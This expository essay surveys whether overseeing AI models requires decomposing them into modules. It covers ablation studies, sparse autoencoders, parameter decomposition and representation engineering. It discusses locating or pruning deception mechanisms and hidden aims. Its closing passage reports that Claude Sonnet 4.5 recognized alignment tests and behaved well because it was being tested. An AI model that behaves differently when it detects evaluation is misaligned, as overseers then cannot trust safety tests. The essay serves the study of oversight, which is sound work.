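Inferences about the brain are hard to check because nobody has its blueprint. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers fully understand, an early microprocessor used in the Apple I and the Atari games console. They used a simulation accurate down to each of its 3,510 transistors, removing the transistors one at a time and checking whether the processor could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

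Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. The remaining 385 were each necessary for only one or two of the games. A neuroscientist who interpreted these results as if they came from a brain might wrongly conclude that one of the transistors was specific to Donkey Kong.

No transistor is specialized for Donkey Kong, though. Transistors form small circuits that do simple things, such as adding two binary digits, and one game may need a circuit that another doesn't. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers between a few small stores and an arithmetic unit. Nobody could have worked this out from the list of games that failed.

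The processor has modules, of which the arithmetic unit and the stores are very clear examples, so a lack of modules doesn't explain this result. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reached a similar conclusion from systematic damage to a simple electrical system. Even when a system has modules, double dissociations typically won't reveal what they are.

One problem was the choice of behavior, since starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording thought the damage might have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation. Another problem was the size of the damaged parts. Removing a whole graphics chip might have crudely separated some functions, but they doubted this would amount to understanding.

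A neuropsychologist could fairly object that a video game is a bad test, because the tasks that separated HM from KF were far narrower and psychologists chose them to isolate one kind of memory. But auditors of AI models often can't choose such narrow tasks. Deception, for instance, involves working out what someone believes, deciding what to hide and composing a plausible sentence, so as a target for ablation it looks more like playing Donkey Kong than repeating digits.

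Studying the wiring alone wasn't enough either. An earlier analysis grouped the processor's transistors by how they were connected, and some groups matched real roles, such as holding a value from one step to the next. Jonas and Kording found this superficially impressive but thought it brought them no closer to explaining how the processor works. An investigator needs some idea of what the parts might be before they can choose a good task or a piece of the right size to remove.

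### Decomposition as a working hypothesis

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how scientists begin studying a system without knowing its parts. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) summarizes their approach and applies it to neural networks. Decomposition means breaking a system into simpler parts or operations, and localization means assigning each operation to a part. Both are heuristics, strategies worth trying that may fail. Investigators begin with hypothetical parts and revise them as they learn more. Still, localization commits anyone who proposes an operation to showing that something in the system performs it. Investigators may then attempt recomposition, which means building a model from the proposed parts. If the model doesn't behave like the original system, something is missing or wrong.

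Psychologists first proposed that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. The deficits of the patient HM were consistent with this model, but those of another patient, KF, were not, so psychologists added a second route into long-term memory. Their first decomposition was wrong, but it was specific enough for evidence from one patient to contradict it.

Localization and decomposition may not work for some systems at all. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that these two strategies define mechanistic explanation, and that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both. If they are right, philosophers who think that all explanation in biology is mechanistic must either broaden the term "mechanistic" or admit exceptions.

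Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* uses an example to show how a system could have components without having parts in the relevant sense. The molecules in a flowing liquid can trade places without changing the flow, so no molecule has a job of its own. When one neuron signals to another, by contrast, ion channels and neurotransmitters do different jobs and aren't interchangeable. Silberstein argued in 2021 that the brain also has important properties that belong to whole networks. These properties depend on the overall pattern of connections, which many different arrangements of neurons could produce. On this view, taking the brain apart would miss some of what explains its behavior.

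Defenders of mechanistic explanation reply that a component doesn't need a definite location or a sharp boundary. The earlier example of two quantities sharing two neurons supports them, because decomposition succeeded there even though localization to single neurons failed. Silberstein worries that if any pattern, however spread out, may count as a component, the claim that a system has components becomes trivial. In an artificial network, a researcher can reasonably avoid this by requiring that a proposed component, however distributed, be something one can change with the effects the researcher predicted. Many patterns will fail that test. If Silberstein and Chemero are right about some behavior of a network, every candidate may fail it. An overseer could then perhaps still explain the behavior, but would have no separate part to remove.

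Researchers can try to decompose a particular network without settling this dispute first. They can reasonably assume modules as a working hypothesis as long as some result would count against it. If every ablation has side effects everywhere, or if a model rebuilt from the proposed parts behaves differently from the original, they have still learned something about the network even though the modules weren't there.

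An overseer who relies on the decomposition needs it to be correct. Suppose an engineer guesses that a model has a module for knowledge of pathogens, removes it, and finds that the model now fails a test about pathogens and passes one about the rest of biology. Those results are true whether or not the guess was right. But the engineer may also conclude that the knowledge is gone and everything else is intact. If the only support for this is that the removed part was a module, the guess has to be right, and the two tests can't establish that. In Jonas and Kording's study, all three games still started normally after the removal of any one of 1,565 transistors, but a fourth game might have failed.

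## The view that oversight needs modules

If a safety claim depends on dividing a model correctly into parts, a model without modules might be impossible to oversee by examining its internals. Several researchers have argued for something close to this. The easiest way to understand their argument is to count the interactions an overseer would have to check.

### Counting interactions

Suppose a system has 100 parts, any of which might affect any other. An overseer then has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to check. Now suppose the parts form ten modules of ten, with a single link between each pair of modules. Each module has 45 internal pairs, and there are 45 links between modules, so the overseer has only 10 × 45 + 45 = 495 interactions to check.

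The saving grows with the size of the system if the modules themselves form larger modules, as in Simon's hierarchies. With groups of ten at every level, the numbers are:

| Parts | All pairs | Nested modules |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 49,995 |

Making the system ten times larger multiplies the work by about 100 without modules, but only by about ten with nested modules. A single layer of modules isn't enough to keep the growth this low. If 10,000 parts form 1,000 modules with no larger grouping, there are 544,500 interactions, most of them between pairs of modules.

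The calculation assumes that a link between two modules is as easy to understand as a link between two parts. This was true of Simon's building, where one room affected another only through its average temperature. If one module sends another thousands of numbers, researchers have to study the link separately. The calculation also counts possible interactions, and even a network without modules might lack most of them.

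The argument gives a good reason to expect modular systems to be easier to understand, but it doesn't rule out finding evidence that justifies a safety claim about a system without modules. Oversight may still require modules in practice if understanding a system without them takes more effort than any developer will put in.

### From the parts to the whole

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) say that people analyzing a modular system can inspect its modules one at a time and "combine their understanding of each into an understanding of the entire system". In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) adds that modularity matters especially to anyone who hopes to read a network as a computer program with several steps. Such a reading seems to require parts independent enough to be understood in isolation, though Filan calls modularity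 only a "seeming prerequisite".

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue for a similar view on safety grounds. Nobody can test a model on every input, so overseers have to predict what it will do in situations they haven't tried. They can't do this from explanations of single decisions, however many they collect. Kästner and Crook conclude that safety requires knowing the model's functional organization, meaning which components do what and how they work together. They note that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law called for the overseers of high-risk systems to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of those systems.

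One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't predicted this error. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the error easy to explain and predict. An airport weapons scanner with a similar weakness would be dangerous.

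Their longer example is a circuit that detects curves, which Chris Olah and colleagues found in an image classifier called InceptionV1. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm is simple. Early neurons detect short edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and still later ones combine those into full curves. One of the researchers followed this description to set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it responded to test images much as the original did.

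Kästner and Crook don't ask for an explanation of every parameter, and they allow components to be spread across many neurons. Their argument therefore supports requiring parts with identifiable jobs, which is a weaker requirement than having parts whose elements interact mostly with each other. Their examples also fall short of the understanding they call for. The curve circuit is only one piece of InceptionV1, and the discovery about CLIP concerned only some of its neurons. That discovery was a presence claim, and it was useful even though nobody could explain the whole model.

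### Removing a module and debugging a model

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a use for modules that doesn't require understanding how they work. Neuroscientists can associate language or memory with a region of the brain long before they can explain what happens there. Similarly, if a network had a region responsible for deception, or for pursuing goals of its own, engineers could find it and set its weights to zero. Ngo calls this "module pruning". The model would probably lose some useful abilities too, so the engineers would train it further, hoping it would recover them without fully rebuilding the unwanted module. Ngo also suggests that it might help to train a model to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehavior forms a module that engineers can then delete.

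Ngo describes this last idea as highly speculative and is very uncertain whether advanced AI systems will have modules that match the traits people care about. He considers the evidence mixed, since some circuits do recognizable jobs but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The comparison with the brain may also be misleading. Nearby neurons in a brain can communicate faster and with fewer resources than distant ones, which encourages local modules, but a standard artificial network has no such distances. Even if pruning seemed to work, the engineers would still have to support the claim that deception hadn't survived elsewhere or returned during the extra training.

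A more demanding proposal treats oversight as debugging. Suppose a customer-service model sometimes reveals account numbers. The overseers first *localize* the fault by finding the mechanism responsible, and they test whether they have found the right one by searching for inputs on which the model leaks a number while that mechanism is inactive. They then *intervene*, changing the mechanism so that, on a specified set of inputs, the leaks stop and nothing else changes. Finally, they *certify* the repair by proving that no input in that set produces a leak.

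The second stage requires functional modularity, at least on the chosen inputs, because the repair must have no side effects there. But the proposal allows mechanisms to overlap and to duplicate one another, and it doesn't guarantee that a model will be harmless on every input. Programmers, similarly, can prove that particular routines are free of particular faults, but not that a web browser will never crash.

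Certification doesn't strictly require modules. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts, and a developer could run them all. There are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, too many to run, so a proof about them would have to exploit some regularity in the network. Modules would be one such regularity, but there may be others.

### Would anyone understand the modules?

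In *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, Filan (2020) hoped that developers could make networks easier to understand by regularizing for transparency, which means adding a training penalty that discourages opaque solutions. Developers would then examine the model before release to determine whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. Filan was working on ways to make networks modular for this purpose.

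In the discussion below the post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that this would work. He thought the effort of understanding a network might grow only in proportion to its size if the network came out "nice and modular". But he expected it to grow faster, because modularity that makes sense to a human would be hard to identify "even when present".

They also disagreed about what to regularize for. Filan wanted a property with a clean mathematical definition, since training can optimize it directly. Shah agreed that this would make the training easier, but saw no reason to expect the result to be easier for people to understand.

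Later work supports Shah on this point. Filan and colleagues measured structural modularity, which doesn't reveal what a network's groups of neurons do. Filan accepts in his dissertation that modules must also have some relevance to what the network does. He found that only some of the groups his method picked out mattered to performance and responded consistently to features of the input.

Shah's other main objection was cost. He thought that even if the work on modularity succeeded perfectly, a model its developers understood might cost 100 times as much as one they didn't. Filan agreed that this was probably too expensive. But he thought the figure was too high if Shah had based it on existing studies of image classifiers, because later efforts would benefit from what researchers had learned from those studies. Shah answered that he had made the number up, and that existing studies implied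 a far higher one. Training an image classifier cost about $50, while understanding one had taken roughly ten person-years, or $2.5 million. That made understanding 50,000 times as expensive as training, though he thought including the cost of collecting data might reduce the ratio by a factor of ten.

Filan also pointed out that training costs rise faster than model size. From the scaling laws of the time, he estimated that:

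training cost ∝ (number of parameters)^1.6

A model with ten times as many parameters would then cost about 40 times as much to train. If the cost of analysis followed the table above, it would rise about tenfold with nested modules, becoming cheaper relative to training, and about 100-fold without them, becoming more expensive. Even with nested modules, a model would have to be about 30,000 times larger for the ratio of analysis cost to training cost to fall from 50,000 to 100. These figures assume that people do the analysis, so automating it could change them a great deal.

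Shah also worried that an overseer's description of a module could miss something dangerous, just as programmers write bugs into code they understand. Filan suggested retraining each module to fit its description better. He hoped that if developers did this separately for each module, any remaining errors would be unrelated and would only make the model perform worse. Shah answered that developers could also try running the description in place of the module. He guessed that this wouldn't work very well, because even good descriptions have such gaps, but developers could test it.

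Another participant quoted a bleaker prediction by Wei Dai, who expected a human-level AI trained only for capability to contain so many interacting modules that no team could understand it. He compared it to "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence". Filan thought training could plausibly find simpler solutions, since few people had looked for them, but he considered it an open question whether transparency was feasible.

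### Modules and hardware

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, hold that a system is more interpretable the more it allows localization. They reason by analogy with simpler models. A generalized additive model, for example, makes a prediction by adding up a separate function of each input:

prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

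When no term in a model mixes two inputs, it's easy to see what each input contributes. But most real problems depend on combinations of inputs, and each combination needs another term. With 20 inputs there are 190 pairs but more than a million combinations of all sizes, so counting only pairs can greatly understate the number of terms to inspect.

Deep networks mix their inputs freely. Seet and colleagues attribute this partly to hardware, since clusters of graphics chips can move so much information so quickly that computations don't have to stay local. They propose machines with slower communication between more capable units. One candidate, built from moving molecules, looks efficient and easy to simulate, but nobody has a practical way to make it.

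This is an argument by analogy, without experiments, and the human brain is an awkward example for it. Communication in the brain is slow and much of its processing is local, yet the brain is notoriously hard to interpret. Seet and colleagues say this is because biological neurons compute functions that human mathematics describes poorly. If so, localization isn't enough, because the parts must also do things that people have concepts for, and Shah worried that the parts of modular networks might not. Seet and colleagues also name superposition as a central obstacle to localization, although it needn't prevent localization to subspaces.

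### Two conclusions from one premise

People who think that oversight needs modules can draw two conclusions. One is that developers should build modular models, as Filan and Seet and colleagues recommend. This doesn't follow from the premise alone, because modules might be necessary for understanding but not sufficient. The modular models must also perform well enough for developers to use them. Filan had cited a method that trains networks to behave like small decision trees, which are easy to read. Shah pointed out that the trees did worse than an ordinary network on a task much simpler than recognizing speech. When recognizing consonants such as "p" and "t" in audio, the trees scored about 0.75 and the network about 0.95, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

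The other conclusion is that interpretability will fail as a way of overseeing ordinary models. This follows only if ordinary models lack suitable modules, or if finding them takes too much work. Kästner and Crook are more optimistic, because they expect training to produce specialized components that researchers can discover. Shah relied on the second condition. He thought preventing disasters by other means, such as regulation, safety tests and better training methods, was more promising than asking developers to decide whether an arbitrary network is dangerous. He cited Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, who argued that anyone faced with that task has already lost and should instead design training so that deceptive models don't arise.

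The weakest step in the case for modules is the assumption that overseers need an account of the whole model. They may well need one to support a claim that something is absent from the whole model. But the researchers who studied CLIP predicted a failure from only some of its neurons. Seet and colleagues also concede that developers can control a model without fully understanding it, for instance by adding a chosen direction to its activations to shift its behavior. To show that oversight in general needs modules, one would have to show that it always depends on such claims of absence, and that no other evidence could support them.

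## The view that features or learned mechanisms are enough

Someone can accept that overseers must divide a network into parts without expecting those parts to be groups of neurons. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as three steps: divide the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. They don't regard neurons, attention heads or layers as natural units, and some representations seem to span several layers, so the first step needs a different kind of part.

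On this view, the right parts are the ones that training produced, whichever neurons they involve. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features in the activations, and a newer family of methods, parameter decomposition, to look for mechanisms in the weights.

### Features in the activations

Older statistical methods can find at most as many directions as an activation has dimensions. A network in superposition represents more features than that, so these methods must miss some. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limit by learning a dictionary with far more entries than the activation has dimensions.

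The autoencoder is itself a small network with two layers. The first layer, the encoder, takes an activation from the model and gives each dictionary entry a strength, which is zero for most entries. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction d by its strength s and adds up the results:

reconstruction = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ

In the classic version, training adjusts both layers to make the following quantity small:

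loss = ‖activation − reconstruction‖² + λ × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)

The first term penalizes errors, the second penalizes the use of many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

Researchers hope that a sparse dictionary will match the features the model uses, but it may not. Suppose a model represents "red" along (1, 0) and "triangle" along (0, 1), so a red triangle produces the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with those two entries reconstructs this activation perfectly with strengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary also has an entry for "red triangle" along (1, 1)/√2, that entry alone can reconstruct the activation with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the combined entry, even if the model handles color and shape separately.

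A related fault is feature splitting, in which several narrow entries tend to replace one broad entry as researchers enlarge the dictionary. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one entry for every activation in the training data, which makes it a lookup table that explains nothing. Some researchers doubt that splitting is a problem, though, because a narrow feature may be as real as a broad one.

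Dictionaries also leave a good deal out. When researchers replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computation. Sharkey and colleagues add that much of the error is predictable from the original activation. The dictionaries therefore seem to miss something systematic. Sometimes they miss a concept that matters for safety. Dictionaries trained on ordinary web text generally had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations did.

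These faults do little harm to a presence claim but much more to an absence claim, because an auditor could read all 16 million entries, find nothing dangerous, and still know nothing about what the dictionary left out.

Even a perfect feature dictionary would describe only what the network represents at some layer. It wouldn't show how the weights compute one set of features from another, which parameter decomposition is meant to reveal.

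### Mechanisms in the weights

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered across many neurons in several layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that a single direction in the space of all the network's weights still corresponds to that fact. Changing the weights along this direction changes the output when the network is processing text that calls for the fact, but removing the direction makes no difference on any other text.

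Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, expresses the network's weights as a sum of components and trains the components to meet three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights. The loss is the mean squared difference between their sum and those weights.
- **Minimality:** each input needs as few components as possible. The method estimates how much each component matters to the output on a given input, runs the network with only the highest-scoring components, and trains them to reproduce the original output.
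- **Simplicity:** each component contains as little machinery as possible. The loss penalizes components whose weight matrices use many independent directions or span many layers.

The simplicity criterion is there because the whole network, taken as one component, would satisfy the other two. The earlier example of two quantities in two neurons shows why minimality matters as well. There, inputs A and B each connect to both neurons, and one can divide the four weights by neuron or by quantity:

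| | A to neuron 1 | B to neuron 1 | A to neuron 2 | B to neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| By neuron, part 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| By neuron, part 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| By quantity, part 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| By quantity, part 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

The parts of each division add up to the whole network, and all four parts are equally simple. But an input that contains A and no B requires both parts of the division by neuron and only one part of the division by quantity. Minimality therefore favors the division by quantity, although each of its parts runs through both neurons.

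Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three networks with only small errors.

But the method didn't scale well. Bushnaq and Braun (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, call it impractical because it takes too much compute and is sensitive to its settings. In their replacement, the basic unit is a "subcomponent", which belongs to a single weight matrix, reads one direction and writes one direction. They check which subcomponents an input needs by removing random combinations of the others, wholly or partly. The new method let them decompose slightly larger models.

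In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) made the test harsher and applied it to a full language model. For each token, an adversary searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal does the most damage, and training then reduces that damage. The harsher test is meant to exclude lookup tables, which have a separate component for every text that reproduces the model's output on that text alone. For any given text, all the other components would count as unneeded. Removing all of them would preserve the output, but they would interfere if the adversary left some of them on.

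The model was tiny by current standards, with four layers and 67 million parameters, and the researchers decomposed the 28 million parameters outside its word embeddings. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, the decomposition used about 10,000, with an average of 205 per token. When the researchers made between half and four times as many available, the number used hardly changed. Transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, used more entries whenever they had more. Most subcomponents in the attention layers spanned several heads, which supports the claim that heads aren't natural units.

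The researchers also edited one subcomponent by hand to make the model turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit largely worked, but they had chosen an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects.

In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about, but their own tests give some reason for caution. An adversary with 20 steps to search for damaging removals changed the model's predictions moderately. With 320 steps it changed them beyond recognition, so some removals that should have been harmless weren't. Braun and colleagues want a decomposition to survive more of these attacks than this one does, though they don't think it should have to survive all of them, since an adversary can exploit random noise in unused parts of the network.

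One of their examples shows that a small explanation can mislead. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents, with everything else switched off, raise this to 0.895. They form two sensible pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other responding to the verb. These six are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress the pathways that favor other words. When an adversary could choose which other subcomponents to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A more robust explanation needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the adversary could reduce the probability to 0.443.

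### Is there one right decomposition?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has one true set of features, as researchers who complain about feature splitting usually assume. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the true level. A neuron's firing may be a single step in one explanation and a complicated mechanism of ion channels in another. If networks are similar, a small dictionary and a large one could both be right, at different levels of detail. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behavior and intervene, which depends on those people's goals.

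This is persuasive for decompositions that differ only in detail, but some contradict each other. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two groups of researchers who studied the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. Both explanations looked valid, but an overseer deciding whether the model is safe can't accept both.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use criteria from the philosophy of science to choose between explanations. Besides accuracy, they put most weight on whether an explanation is simple, predicts observations beyond those used to construct it, and is hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve its balance between accuracy and complexity. They think sparse autoencoders do poorly on this last criterion. Some dictionary entries barely affect the model's output, so researchers could alter them freely, and researchers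 often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason.

One remedy is to measure simplicity by description length, the number of bits needed to write an explanation down, instead of by the number of active entries. Picking out one entry takes about 10 bits in a dictionary of 1,000 entries and about 20 bits in a dictionary of a million. Splitting a feature makes the dictionary bigger, so it is worthwhile only if it saves enough bits elsewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that this change prevented unwanted splitting and gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size. It didn't guarantee that the entries matter to what the model does.

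Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add a requirement about how the parts fit together. An explanation should be compositional, meaning that people can describe each part individually and the descriptions combine into an account of the whole. It should also be faithful to the model's internal computation and as concise as possible. Their example is a classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies an animal and its color. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire in a diagram of the model:

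| Description of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and color pathways entangled | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Animal and color pathways separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The shortest description is also the most modular, but this depends on the classifier not needing the connection between the two pathways. If color did depend on the animal, the third description would be wrong.

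A shorter description isn't always easier to understand either, since its parts may not match any concept people have. Gauderis and colleagues therefore count a more compact description as an improvement only if the bits it saves outweigh the added difficulty of interpreting it. Nobody has a good measure of that difficulty. Gauderis and colleagues hope that people can understand most of the regularities a capable model relies on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a conjecture of this kind the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true.

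Williams and colleagues could accept all of these criteria and still deny that the criteria identify one true decomposition. Even the stable number of subcomponents in the 67-million-parameter model depends on a particular definition of simplicity, and Braun and colleagues say they have no reason to think theirs is the best. Overseers can probably accept this. To support a safety claim, a decomposition has to be accurate and complete in the respects the claim depends on, and more than one decomposition could meet that requirement.

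### Is this modularity under another name?

The view that learned mechanisms are enough still depends on modularity to some extent. Braun and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and say that "without modularity" nobody could divide it into separable functional units. In *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host reports that Sharkey describes the original method as a sort of "model unmerging". You imagine that the network began as a giant mixture of experts, a model whose layers contain many sub-networks, only a few of which run on each piece of text.

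This is a weak form of functional modularity, in which removing a part doesn't change the output on inputs that don't need it. The parts of a module must also interact far more with each other than with the rest of the system. A subcomponent that reads one direction and writes another has almost no internal parts, so nearly all its interactions are with the rest of the system, and the same is true of a single feature. Groups of subcomponents might qualify as modules. Braun and colleagues devised a way to form such groups but rarely used it, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

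The view therefore still faces the problem of counting interactions. Ten thousand subcomponents form about 50 million pairs. The 205 that are active on a typical token form only 20,910, but the next token may use a different 205. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose 205 subcomponents from 10,000. Real text will produce only a tiny fraction of these combinations, but an overseer can't say in advance which ones.

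Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation fails if it has more connections than anyone can put together. They expect the number to stay manageable because, according to a theorem they cite, any efficiently computable function breaks down into simple functions of a few variables each, and the number of these simple functions grows only polynomially. But polynomial growth can still produce a very large number, since 10,000 squared is 100 million. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a trained network computes the function this way.

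Listing the interactions is also not enough to understand them. Braun and colleagues' diagrams summarize each interaction as one number, which applies only to the input they measured. Nobody could calculate the model's output from such a diagram. In a preliminary analysis, they found signs that subcomponents interact more simply than they might have, but they don't treat this as settled.

They hope eventually to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model. This works only if the parts that explain one input don't disturb the explanation of another, so they test whether supposedly unneeded parts cause damage. They aren't sure that the current decomposition is robust enough. Without that assurance, an auditor could correctly explain a million responses and still be unable to conclude that the model contains no mechanism for deception.

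The approach also depends on different mechanisms being active at different times. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one reader worried that the circuits behind dangerous deception might be active on a large share of tokens. A researcher on the paper replied that the method can find mechanisms that are almost always active, and had found one that directs attention to the preceding tokens. But if a layer contained many circuits that all ran on every token, the method would have trouble telling them apart. One of those circuits could carry a hidden aim that influenced everything the model wrote.

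## The view that a model can be overseen without taking it apart

Overseers find more interactions between parts than anyone can check, whether they look for groups of neurons or for learned mechanisms. Some researchers respond that overseers need signals that help them catch or correct bad behavior, rather than a list of parts, and that these signals can be useful even to people who can't explain the model.

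### Short explanations of large models

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) defends this view by comparing AI models with other complex systems. Meteorologists forecast the weather by studying larger patterns rather than tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron, because too many weak influences contribute to each outcome. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, and the causes of a model's choices may be just as messy.

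The article also argues that advanced models are probably too large to summarize without losing important details. Their weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that someone can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model more than a billionfold. If that were possible without losing much, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A summary could capture the main patterns, but it would omit the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

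This is a good argument against expecting a short account of everything a model does, but a weaker one against trying to explain one behavior. Large computer programs don't fit into a paragraph either, yet programmers can find the routine that matters for a particular fault. They can do this largely because programs are modular, so the comparison may not help with a model that isn't.

The other argument for this view is interpretability's track record. Researchers took months to find a group of neurons that seemed to perform a task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the group did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. An AI Frontiers article concludes that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". That is too harsh. The article counts saliency maps as a failure, but they only highlight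 the parts of an input that seem to matter and were never an attempt to find mechanisms. Its author also helps to develop the alternative it recommends. But some leading interpretability researchers are disappointed with the field's results too.

### Starting from whole representations

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) present the alternative, a top-down approach of the same name. They borrow a distinction from neuroscience between explaining thought by the connections among neurons and explaining it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Representation engineers study the patterns rather than the connections.

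To find a pattern for honesty, researchers give a model the same material twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. They record the activations as it responds and subtract one set from the other, which mostly cancels out whatever the two runs share. They then use a standard statistical method to find the main direction in these differences, called the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. To score a new activation, they measure how far it extends along the vector.

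The method depends on the two sets of prompts differing only in the intended way. Suppose a model represents honesty and formality separately, and the instruction to be honest also makes its responses more formal. If the average difference is 4 units of honesty and 3 of formality, the score will be:

score = 0.8 × honesty + 0.6 × formality

An honest but casual response (honesty 1, formality −2) scores −0.4 on the "honesty" detector, while a dishonest but formal one (honesty −1, formality 2) scores 0.4. The detector therefore ranks the dishonest response as more honest.

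Zou and colleagues tested a reading vector for truth on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest Llama 2 chat model got 30% right when they took the answer it assigned the highest probability. It got 59% right when they asked it to rate the truth of each answer, and between 66% and 70% when they used the reading vector. In a smaller version of the model, the vector got between 50% and 54% right, hardly better than the 50% from asking.

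Like a probe's accuracy, these scores show only a correlation. For stronger evidence, Zou and colleagues recommend amplifying the pattern as well as ablating it, and then restoring it to see whether the lost ability returns. They can also control the model by adding the vector to its activations or subtracting it. A fixed vector shifts the activations in the same direction for every input. They got better control by computing a new difference for each input, though this requires extra runs of the model.

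*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes representation engineering as making no attempt to break the network into individual units. The approach still makes assumptions about how the network is organized. Reading a concept from the activations assumes that it looks similar there from one context to another. Controlling a concept also assumes that researchers can change it without disturbing much else, which is a limited kind of functional modularity. Neither requires the weights to fall into groups or researchers to describe the rest of the model.

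Zou and colleagues also argue that circuits could never fully explain these networks, because networks often keep working after researchers remove entire layers. This doesn't follow, because a system with backups still has parts, and an engineer could describe both a part and its backup. Backups do make ablation less reliable, though, whether researchers remove a layer or a direction.

### Judging methods by their use

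In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had turned away from complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues propose judging methods by "proxy tasks", measurable problems in today's models that resemble problems they expect in future models. They recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model.

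One research team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately the learned dictionaries reconstructed activations. The reconstructions improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the dictionaries to be useful. The team learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that classifiers built from a few dictionary features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The dictionaries helped researchers find things they hadn't thought to look for, but when they already knew what they wanted to study, collecting examples of it usually worked better.

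Proponents' main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing its most ethical option to pass them. Lindsey's team made a vector for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The team had only a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside the model.

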